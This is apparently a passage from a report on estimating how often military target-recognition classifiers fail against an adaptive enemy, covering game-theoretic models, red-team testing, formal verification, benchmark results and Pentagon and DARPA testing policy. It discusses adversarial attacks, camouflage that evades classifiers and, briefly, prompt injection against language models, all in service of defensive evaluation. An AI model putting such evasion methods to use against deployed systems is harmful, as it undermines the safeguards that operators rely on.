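*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, solves a whole game of this kind. A defender watches a stream of users, some of whom are attackers. Each attacker chooses how to behave, while ordinary users behave as they always have. The payoffs are:

- Attacker: the reward from its behaviour, minus a fixed cost if the defender detects it
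- Defender: minus the attacker's payoff, minus the expected cost of false alarms

The game isn't zero-sum, because false alarms hurt only the defender. But the attacker can't affect the loss they cause, which depends on the classifier and the ordinary users. Adding that loss to the attacker's payoff therefore doesn't change its best responses, and it makes the game zero-sum with the same equilibria. Standard methods can solve the zero-sum game quickly.

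Suppose a fielder watches lorries on a supply road, and one in five belongs to the enemy. A lorry makes between one and four trips a night. The enemy gains 1 from each trip, even if the fielder later catches the lorry, and loses 4 if the lorry is caught. The fielder loses 2 for each false alarm. These invented figures give the following equilibrium.

| Trips | Ordinary lorries | Enemy lorries | Chance that the fielder flags the lorry |
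|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The enemy gains 2 whether a lorry makes two trips, three (3 − 0.25 × 4) or four (4 − 0.5 × 4), so it has no reason to change its mix. The fielder has no reason to change either. Of all the lorries on the road, 4% are enemy lorries making four trips and 8% are ordinary lorries making four trips. Flagging both groups gains the fielder 4% × 4 and loses it 8% × 2, which are equal. The gain and loss are also equal at three trips.

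Dritsoula and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The defender can play optimally using only rules that flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker exceeds some threshold. With 20 possible behaviours, that cuts the number of rules from over a million to 21. The defender usually has to pick the threshold at random. In the lorry example, it flags lorries making three or more trips with probability 1/4, only those making four trips with probability 1/4, and none with probability 1/2. The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only in the more rewarding behaviours, so enemy lorries make three trips twice as often as four, as ordinary lorries do.

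At this equilibrium the fielder misses 80% of enemy lorries, but the classifier still halves the enemy's gain, because without it every enemy lorry would make four trips and gain 4. If the fielder always flagged lorries that made four trips and no others, the enemy would stop at three and gain 3. The fielder should therefore care more about what the enemy gets done than about the miss rate.

The fielder's odds also cap the enemy's gain at 2 however it behaves, so they protect against a careless or irrational enemy. They don't depend on an exact penalty for false alarms. In the lorry example, the odds stay the same for any penalty between about 1.7 and 3.3.

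Dritsoula and colleagues set out the model's limits. It assumes that the attacker keeps its reward even when caught, which they say doesn't fit spam, because a spammer gains nothing from a blocked message. The assumption would fit a launcher that the fielder finds only after it has fired, but not one destroyed on its way to the firing point. The model also assumes that the attacker's loss from being caught is the same for every behaviour and equal to the defender's gain, and that both sides know all these figures. If the enemy really loses 3 instead of 4 when a lorry is caught, four trips become its best choice, at 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and the fielder no longer holds it to 2.

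### When the fielder isn't sure what the enemy wants

Game theorists usually assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, or at least that both start from the same beliefs about them. Rios Insua and colleagues find this unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to conceal such things. They propose adversarial risk analysis, which advises only the defender and treats the enemy's choice as an uncertain event to forecast. For a fielder, the procedure would be:

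1. List what the enemy could do and what it would weigh in choosing.
2. Replace each unknown payoff or belief with a range of values and their probabilities.
3. Draw one value from each range, work out the enemy's best response, and repeat many times. The share of draws in which a presentation comes out best is its forecast probability.
4. Choose the model that does best on average against this forecast.

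Suppose the fielder thinks that b, the value of staying bare, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. Then b has a 30% chance of being below 0.35 and a 76% chance of being below 0.58. The expected miss rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5% for model B and 0.76 × 60% + 0.24 × 2% ≈ 46.1% for model A, so the fielder chooses model B. If the model of the enemy is right, model B's actual miss rate will be either 5% or 40%, so a commander who plans for 15.5% will be wrong in both cases.

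Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues built a spam filter this way in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2019). An earlier filter by Dalvi and colleagues identified which original messages the spammer would change into the message it received, and gave each full weight. The new filter weights each possible original by the probability that the spammer would make that change. It estimates this probability from 1,000 simulated spammers.

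Naveiro and colleagues tested it on the attack described earlier, in which a spammer adds one innocent-looking word to spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 50% of the spam, and the new one missed 17.7%. The new filter also wrongly blocked about 2% of legitimate mail, while the ordinary one blocked about 7%. With up to two added words, the share of spam missed was as follows.

| Collection | Ordinary filter | Filter using risk analysis |
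|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 100% | 5.7% |

These are large improvements, but Naveiro and colleagues set the simulated spammer's payoffs to the averages of the ranges that the filter assumed, so the filter's guess about the spammer's goals was right on average. They also tested what happened when the spammer's belief about its chance of being caught differed from the filter's assumption. The new filter stayed at least 87% accurate, and when the difference was large, it beat a filter that treated the assumed belief as certain. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, allowing for too much uncertainty made the new filter worse. This is decent evidence that the method can cope with mistakes about the enemy's beliefs. But the test didn't vary the spammer's goals, so it gives little evidence about how the method copes with mistakes about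 those, which matter most here.

In a war, intelligence analysts would have to supply the ranges, and they might disagree. If one analyst puts b between 0.2 and 0.7 and another puts it between 0 and 0.5, model B's expected miss rate is 15.5% for the first and 29.5% for the second. More test images wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it concerns the enemy's plans. In this case both analysts would still choose model B, so the fielder can pick a model without deciding who is right, but it can't rely much on the forecast error rate.

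The enemy's beliefs are harder to estimate than its goals. To predict whether a crew will use nets, the fielder has to judge what the crew expects the classifier to detect. That depends on what the crew thinks the fielder expects of it, and so on without end. Rios Insua and colleagues end this chain of reasoning where the defender has no more information, and assume a distribution that favours no particular answer at that point.

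### An enemy that fakes its preferences

The fielder could try to learn the enemy's goals by watching what it does, but an enemy that knows this has a reason to act as if it had different goals.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a leader who learns the follower's payoffs from its responses. In a version of the paper's example, each side has a risky move and a safe move. The leader scores 1 if both play risky and 0 otherwise. If the follower plays safe, it always scores 0.1. If it plays risky, it scores 1 when the leader plays safe and 0 when the leader plays risky. An honest follower will play risky as long as the leader does so no more than 90% of the time. The leader therefore plays risky 90% of the time, and the follower averages 0.1. If the follower acts as though its safe move were worth 0.99, the leader has to cut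 its risky play to 1% of the time to get the follower to take the risk, and the follower averages 0.99 instead of 0.1.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can always efficiently compute a best or nearly best lie about its own preferences. But as long as the follower keeps acting on those false preferences, the leader still gets at least the payoff it could guarantee itself against any follower.

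An attacker can also gain by pretending to be irrational. *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, gives an example in which a defender can protect only one of two targets. Against an attacker who always makes the best choice, the defender protects the first target and gets a payoff of 10, while the attacker gets 1. If the attacker instead strikes at random for long enough, the defender concludes that the attacker is random and moves its guard to the second target, where an unopposed attack would do the most harm. The defender's payoff then drops to −9.5 and the attacker's rises to 4.5.

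Nguyen and colleagues prove that the attacker gains nothing from this trick in zero-sum security games, because it has to keep pretending, and every departure from its best response helps the defender. An army, however, can stop pretending whenever it chooses. Suppose an enemy that cares only about being missed leaves its launchers bare for months, as if speed mattered more than anything else. The fielder concludes that b is above 0.58 and deploys model A, expecting to miss 2% of launchers. The enemy then disguises all its launchers, and the model misses 60%. The enemy might lose some launchers during the deception, since both models find nearly all the bare ones. The deception would be worthwhile only if the enemy gained enough before the fielder switched models.

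A fielder that had ignored the enemy's staged behaviour and deployed model B would have missed at most 40%. The best argument for the pessimistic ceiling is that it needs no information the enemy can fake. Nguyen and colleagues offer a less drastic defence, in which the defender decides in advance how to respond to each behaviour it might observe, knowing that the attacker will choose which behaviour to show. In their simulations, this greatly reduced the defender's losses.

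### Do real opponents choose the best response?

All these calculations assume an enemy that works out what is best for it, or at least behaves as if it had. Researchers have tested this assumption with people playing security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to strike. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) point out in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* that most scheduling systems in real use, including ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS, assumed perfectly rational attackers. An earlier version of the study, *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, used models of human error instead and reported better results against human subjects than the leading alternative.

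One of those models is quantal response. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with the probability of each option proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's payoff. If λ is 0, they choose at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. In the launcher example, this model gives these miss rates for model B.

| λ | Enemy wants only to be missed | Enemy also gains 0.5 by staying bare |
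|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 11.6% |
| Perfect choice | 40% | 5% |

If the enemy wants only to be missed, its mistakes lower the miss rate, and 40% remains a ceiling. If it also gains by not hiding its launchers, its mistakes raise the miss rate, because some crews hide when they would do better to hurry. A fielder who expected a 5% miss rate could face more than three times that rate from a slightly error-prone enemy. A low forecast that relies on the enemy's other goals is therefore more fragile than a zero-sum ceiling.

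Modelling human error may not be the best way to deal with it. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues instead looked for a strategy that holds up when attackers depart from the expected choice. Robust methods have since beaten quantal response models in some experiments, even when the modellers had plenty of data on their subjects.

People also make mistakes in consistent directions. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people give losses more weight than equal gains, exaggerate small probabilities and judge results against a personal reference point. A classifier designed for rational applicants can then be too strict, rejecting honest applicants when people don't try to game it, or too weakly defended when they game it more than a rational person would.

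Lv and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets, including credit and spam records, and on one artificial dataset. Classifiers designed for rational people were 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate when the simulated people had such biases. Classifiers that allowed for the biases did 9 to 13 points better against the same people. This is good evidence that the assumption of rationality matters, but the size of the gain is less convincing because the simulated people had the same kinds of bias the new method was built to expect.

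Loss aversion could change the launcher forecast. When b is 0.5, a crew facing model B gains 0.5 in speed by leaving its launcher bare but lowers its chance of being missed by 0.35. A rational crew accepts that trade. If the crew weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the default in Lv and colleagues' experiments, the loss counts as 0.79 and outweighs the gain in speed. The crew then uses a net, and the miss rate is 40% instead of 5%.

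Armies may not share the biases of experimental subjects. Crews follow orders and doctrine, and a commander may overrule a nervous crew. Crews that choose badly also lose their launchers, so an army may come close to its best response without anyone calculating it. Dritsoula and colleagues cite similar evidence from sport, where studies found that professional players mixed their moves in roughly the proportions that equilibrium predicts. The players had probably learned this from their opponents' habits.

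Experiments on classifiers are closer to the military problem than games about guards. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) studied how people evade an email filter and built a simulated evader that closely matched their behaviour. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, partly funded this work. In *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Davis, also at Sandia, proposed recruiting people with red-team experience, who know how to play the enemy in a test, to get past a program that detects network intruders. A model would then be trained to predict what such attackers do. Experienced testers should be a better guide to a skilled enemy than ordinary subjects. But an expert told to evade a detector will try to evade it, even when a real crew would leave its launcher uncovered and start firing.

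## Can a test before fielding estimate the error rate under a best-responding enemy?

Testers can measure how often a classifier misses the presentations they show it. To estimate the error rate under a best-responding enemy from those measurements, they must have tried the presentation the enemy will choose and be able to predict that choice.

### How many trials a bound takes

Suppose testers show a classifier 299 launchers, picked at random from a fixed mix of presentations, and it recognises every one. If its true miss rate on that mix were 1%, the chance of a clean run would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. With a higher miss rate, a clean run would be even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the average miss rate is at most 1%. In general, n trials without a miss give an upper bound of

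1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

The bound is much weaker for any one presentation. If crews disguised 5% of the launchers as lorries, only about 15 of the 299 trials involve a disguise. Fifteen trials without a miss show only that the miss rate for disguised launchers is at most about 18%. If none of the launchers was under a farm tarpaulin, the test gives no bound for tarpaulins, because a classifier that missed every launcher under one would have got the same perfect score.

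The testers could instead run 299 trials for each of three listed presentations, 897 in all. If the classifier misses nothing, they can be 95% confident that even the worst of the three has a miss rate of at most 1%, because a presentation with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. Few classifiers would pass, since even one that missed only 0.5% of launchers in every presentation would have about a 1% chance of completing all 897 trials without a miss. Testers who allow one miss per presentation need 473 trials of each.

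A large number of images can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If the 299 images came from ten drives past a launcher, and the classifier either caught or missed the launcher throughout each drive, the testers have only ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

Picking a model after seeing the results causes a similar problem. If ten models each miss slightly more than 1% of launchers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them passes its own 299-trial test. The testers should therefore retest the chosen model on new images.

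Testers cannot run enough trials to cover an open-ended search by the enemy. Suppose a crew makes ten choices, such as the colour of the net and the angle of the launcher, with four options for each. That gives over a million presentations, and testing each one 299 times would take more than 313 million trials. The testers could try presentations at random, but if one in 10,000 defeats the classifier, 299 random presentations would have only a 3% chance of including one that does. An enemy who ran 30,000 random presentations through a computer simulation would have a 95% chance of finding one.

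Engineers who test aircraft avoid this problem by measuring performance at a few speeds and estimating the rest. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), this works because an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will change abruptly, so estimating its performance between test points tends to make the model look more predictable than it is.

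### A floor from the red team and a ceiling from proof

A red team, made up of testers who play the enemy, can search for presentations that cause high error rates instead of sampling presentations. The highest error rate it finds is a lower bound on the model's worst-case error rate. For example, if the model misses 60% of launchers in a disguise that the enemy could use, its worst-case miss rate is at least 60%.

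The floor has sampling error, and searching makes that error worse. Suppose a red team photographs 100 presentations 20 times each, and the model's true miss rate is 10% for all of them. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one presentation produces six or more misses, an apparent miss rate of at least 30%. The red team should therefore take new photographs of the presentation that produced the most misses. If the model misses 120 of 200 new images, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 54%.

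A red team that finds little hasn't shown that the worst-case miss rate is low. It helps to record how the highest miss rate found rose with effort. If the team had found 30% after one week, 45% after two and 60% after three, a fourth week might well raise it further. Several months without finding a higher rate would be better evidence that the team was near the worst case, although everyone on the team might be overlooking the same thing.

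Formal verification can put an upper limit on the error rate. A program called a verifier uses the network's weights to try to prove that no alteration within a stated set can change the network's answer for a given image. One simple method starts with the range of values each pixel could take, calculates the resulting range of every number in the network, and checks whether the correct label must still get the highest score. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images for which a verifier finds such a proof. The network's error rate for those test images and alterations can be no higher than the remaining share.

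For a fixed model and a fixed set of alterations, then:

error under the best attack found ≤ worst-case error rate ≤ share of images without a proof

The ceiling is often too high, because the proof can fail for an image whose classification no permitted alteration would change. Suppose a network copies one pixel's value into two places and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a method that tracks only the range of each copy, 0 to 1, has to allow for any result from −1 to 1. This overestimate can grow over many layers.

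The proof also covers only alterations that someone has described mathematically. That is easy for a limit such as "every pixel changes by at most 3%", but nobody has a comparable formula for every tarpaulin a farmer might own.

### How wide the gap is on a standard benchmark

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, shows roughly how far apart the floor and ceiling are. In one of its main tests, the attacker may shift each colour value in the small CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice. The ranking uses a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, and also records any stronger reported result.

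| Network | Error on unaltered pictures | Error under the best known attack | Proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.22% | 100% | |
| Top-ranked network | 6.32% | 26.29% | None listed |
| Network built for verification (2020) | 55.27% | 67.36% | 67.76% |

For the network built for verification, the lower and upper bounds on the worst-case error rate are only 0.4 percentage points apart, but the network is a poor classifier that gets two pictures in three wrong under attack. The top-ranked network is far better on every measured figure, though its true worst-case error rate could be anywhere from 26.29% up. A military that insisted on a narrow range would therefore choose the network built for verification.

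Newer methods have improved on the 2020 network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) names Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how sharply a network's output can change with its input, as the clear leaders in provable accuracy for alterations of this size. But the gap hasn't gone away. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes proofs as pessimistic by design compared with the robustness that attacks reveal. Its own method raised provable accuracy on ImageNet from 5.4% to 24.8% for one fairly large size of alteration. (The paper measures the proofs and the attacks on different kinds of alteration, so its two curves don't bracket a single worst case.)

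Hardening a network against attack also makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared hardened CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found the hardened ones 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate.

The attacker in this benchmark may choose a different alteration for each picture. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines this kind of vulnerability as the damage from the most damaging available attack on each input, averaged over the inputs. No fixed mix of the same attacks can do more damage on average.

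Launcher crews may not be free to choose their own camouflage. Suppose half the launchers are in woodland and half are on sand. A classifier misses 60% of launchers under green nets in woodland and 10% of them on sand, and these rates are reversed for tan nets. If the army must issue everyone the same colour, the classifier misses 35% of launchers. If each crew can pick its own net, the classifier misses 60%. Testers who report a worst case need to say which of these they mean.

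### Attacks that take the defence into account

A measured floor on the error rate can be far too low if the attackers didn't study the defence. RobustBench lists several networks that researchers made by adding a defence to a network already in the ranking. The last row of the table below comes from RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

| Original network | Error without the addition | Error with it, standard attacks | Error with it, best known attack |
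|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ranked 1st | 26.29% | 24.72% | 26.90% |
| CIFAR-10, ranked 4th | 28.93% | 27.92% | 31.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ranked 11th | 33.44% | 28.72% | 35.80% |
| CIFAR-100, ranked 1st | 57.34% | 55.22% | 57.75% |

Under the standard attacks, each addition seemed to reduce errors by between one and five percentage points. Under attacks chosen with the addition in mind, the improvement disappeared, and each network did slightly worse than the one it came from. For the network ranked 11th, part of the stronger attack reused alterations designed for the original network. Some of the differences between the first and last columns are too small to show that the additions did harm, but the table is strong evidence that the gains came from the test rather than the defence.

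For many other networks, including the top-ranked one, the best known attack does no better than the standard set. These networks may have no hidden weakness, or perhaps nobody has worked hard enough to find one.

The same problem arises in protecting language models from hidden instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic tests of defences use attacks that don't adapt, which give only a baseline.

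Better test software can catch some of these mistakes. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that first checks whether an attack is working properly, partly by comparing attackers who can see inside the model with attackers who can't. If the better-informed attackers do worse, their search is probably faulty, because they could have ignored the extra information. *Auto-ART* also reports that measuring the size of an alteration in several ways exposes failures that a single measure would miss.

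A red team therefore needs time with the version of the classifier that the fielder intends to deploy. Repeating only the attacks that worked on last year's model has the same limitation as running the standard attacks in the table. Once engineers retrain the classifier, the old floor no longer applies. The red team can quickly check whether its old attacks still work, but the new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked.

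### Why the worst case is not yet the answer

A proven upper bound on the worst-case error rate is also an upper bound on the equilibrium error rate. But the highest error rate a red team finds is not a lower bound on the equilibrium rate, because an enemy with other aims may not use the presentation that produced it.

To estimate the equilibrium error rate, testers must combine the measured miss rates with an estimate of the enemy's payoffs. Even exact knowledge of the payoffs might not be enough. In the earlier example where using a disguise reduces the enemy's payoff by 0.54, the net payoff from disguise against model A is only 0.01 higher than from netting, so the forecast depends on a difference of one percentage point. With 400 trials, the measured miss rate for disguised launchers could easily be wrong by five points. Measuring it to within one point would take about 9,200 trials.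 Until testers run those trials, they can't tell whether the enemy's best response leads to a miss rate of 10% or 60%, so they should report both.

### When every copy fails at once

A fleet of drones may carry identical copies of one model, so a presentation that defeats one of them defeats them all. Suppose the model normally misses 2% of launchers, but there is a 10% chance that the enemy will find a presentation that raises this to 60%. The expected miss rate is

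0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%.

The 7.8% miss rate is an average that no single campaign would produce. If the enemy has 1,000 launchers, the fleet misses either about 20 or about 600. If each launcher had its own independent 7.8% chance of escaping, the number missed would almost always be between 60 and 96. Buying more drones doesn't bring the result closer to the average, because all the drones depend on the same chance event.

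Sending a second drone to check each launcher also helps less than the average miss rate suggests. If the two drones' errors were independent, both would miss a launcher about 0.6% of the time. With identical models, both miss it 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 36% ≈ 3.6% of the time, about six times as often, even if chance differences in viewing angle make their errors independent once the enemy has chosen how to present the launcher. If both drones see the launcher from the same angle, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

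The fielder could give half the drones a different model. If the enemy has an independent 10% chance of defeating each model, the expected miss rate is still 7.8%, but the chance of missing 60% falls from 10% to 1%. The enemy has an 18% chance of defeating just one of the two models, in which case the fleet misses 31%. This only works if the models have different weaknesses, but Fenaux and colleagues' experiments with stand-in models showed that an attack designed for one classifier often works on another.

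The 10% is very hard to measure. Suppose the fielder hires ten red teams that work separately, and one finds a disastrous presentation. The best estimate is then 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The estimate also assumes that the enemy is as skilled as a typical red team and searches for about as long.

### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook warns test teams that average performance often describes an AI system poorly, and that systems built on machine learning will typically need a separate assessment of their worst-case performance. It says conventional experiments may be enough to estimate average performance, but it recommends a series of red-team tests for the worst case, with testers using each result to help choose the next test. It also says formal methods can sometimes bound a trained model's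 worst-case errors.

This advice can be difficult to follow. According to the guidebook, the automated tools for such searches all depend on an accredited simulation, one that officials have approved for the purpose. A simulation may be wrong about how well physical disguises work, as Woo and Lee's outdoor trials showed. The government also sometimes buys a system without getting access to the model inside it, so testers can't verify the network and have to look for its weaknesses by testing the whole system. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the department lacks the capacity to independently check what its AI suppliers deliver.

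The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out the rules for operational testing, which examines a system under realistic conditions. Its measures of an AI model include accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of targets found) and robustness against adversarial inputs. Live-fire testing, which covers how well a system survives attack, must include evasion, the manual's term for deliberately deceiving an AI system. Test organisations should also try to secure access to the model's trained parameters through the purchase contract, to make formal verification possible.

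The manual also requires an independent test set that the developers never see, which stops them from tuning a model to the test. The set should contain unfamiliar examples and grow over time, but it still doesn't adapt to the model.

In June 2025, four months after the guidebook appeared, Carol Kuntz of the think tank CSIS argued in *Artificial Intelligence and War* that the Pentagon lacked tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be. Kuntz warned that this put both military effectiveness and compliance with the law of war at risk, and urged the department to develop tools to measure and reduce AI errors, especially in sensitive uses.

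According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, which partly supports this criticism. Better tools could improve predictions for known conditions, but they couldn't reveal the enemy's options and aims.

CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* calls for a shared set of military test cases, on the grounds that proper benchmarking studies are rare in national security. Shared test cases would make it easier to compare models and find brittle ones early.

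### A red team with different amounts of knowledge

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) should produce better evidence about adaptive enemies. DARPA says on the programme's page, *SABER*, that nobody has practically demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown". This is a reason to doubt both alarming and reassuring laboratory results.

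According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), SABER is a 24-month programme in which a red team repeatedly attacks self-driving ground vehicles and drones in battlefield settings. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages: four months of planning, nine months on ground vehicles with four exercises, the same for drones, and a review of the lessons.

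The most useful part of the plan is its range of access levels for the red team. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. White-box usually means full access, and black-box means queries only. Suppose a red team with hidden-box access caused a miss rate of 15%, and one with white-box access caused 55%. The fielder could then estimate roughly how much a leak would raise the miss rate.

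SABER measures success by the red team's effectiveness, taking account of computing resources and development costs. Most of the experiments on image classifiers leave these out, so SABER's measure could help a fielder predict which attacks an enemy would consider worthwhile. But red-team effectiveness depends on how far an attack degrades the whole system and on the decisions of the person supervising that system, so it isn't an error rate. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also target the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

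The exercises also won't reproduce a contest in which both sides adapt. The red team will learn from each assessment, but there will be no back-and-forth with the blue team, which operates the vehicles. DARPA will share its findings with the blue team, but improving the defences is outside the programme. This one-sided adaptation resembles the follower's half of a Stackelberg game. Each exercise lasts at least seven days, while a real enemy might have months.

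SABER was still under way in 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for the programme and take part in field tests. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

No public military programme appears to report an equilibrium error rate. Neither the measures in DOD Manual 5000.101 nor the guidebook's advice on assessing average and worst-case performance includes one. A military might have classified estimates. To calculate the error rate, its analysts would have to quantify what the enemy wants and the resources each deception would take, and a government would have good reason not to publish those figures.

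### What a reliability statement would have to list

A fielder can still write a useful statement without claiming to know the equilibrium error rate. The statement would list the results for each presentation, the limits of the search and the assumptions about the enemy. The example below uses the launcher figures and some invented test results.

| What to list | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact system | Model B with a daylight camera and a fixed threshold, which flags 3% of other vehicles |
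| Results for each presentation | In 400 independent trials each, it missed 20 bare, 160 netted and 80 disguised launchers; the 95% upper bounds are about 7%, 44% and 24% |
| The red team's search | Six weeks with full access; the best find was farm tarpaulins, with 140 misses in 200 new trials, so the worst case is at least about 64% |
| Any proved ceiling | None for nets, disguises or tarpaulins |
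| The enemy's likely response | About 70% missed if crews mainly want to hide, about 5% if they mainly want to fire quickly |
| Shared failures | Every drone carries model B, so a presentation that defeats one will defeat the fleet |
| When the statement expires | After retraining, a change of sensor, the capture of a drone or the first sighting of a new presentation |

The entry on the enemy's response has to state its assumptions, because the two figures come from the same model and the same test. The statement should also record what the red team knew, how long it searched and what it could change. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low miss rate came from a good classifier or a weak search.

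Model B's random-sample error rate was 11%, but a commander who has to move a convoy within range of hidden launchers would do better to plan for 70%. If intelligence officers later learn that the enemy has no spare tarpaulins, the commander can use the 44% bound for nets instead, until someone finds a worse presentation.
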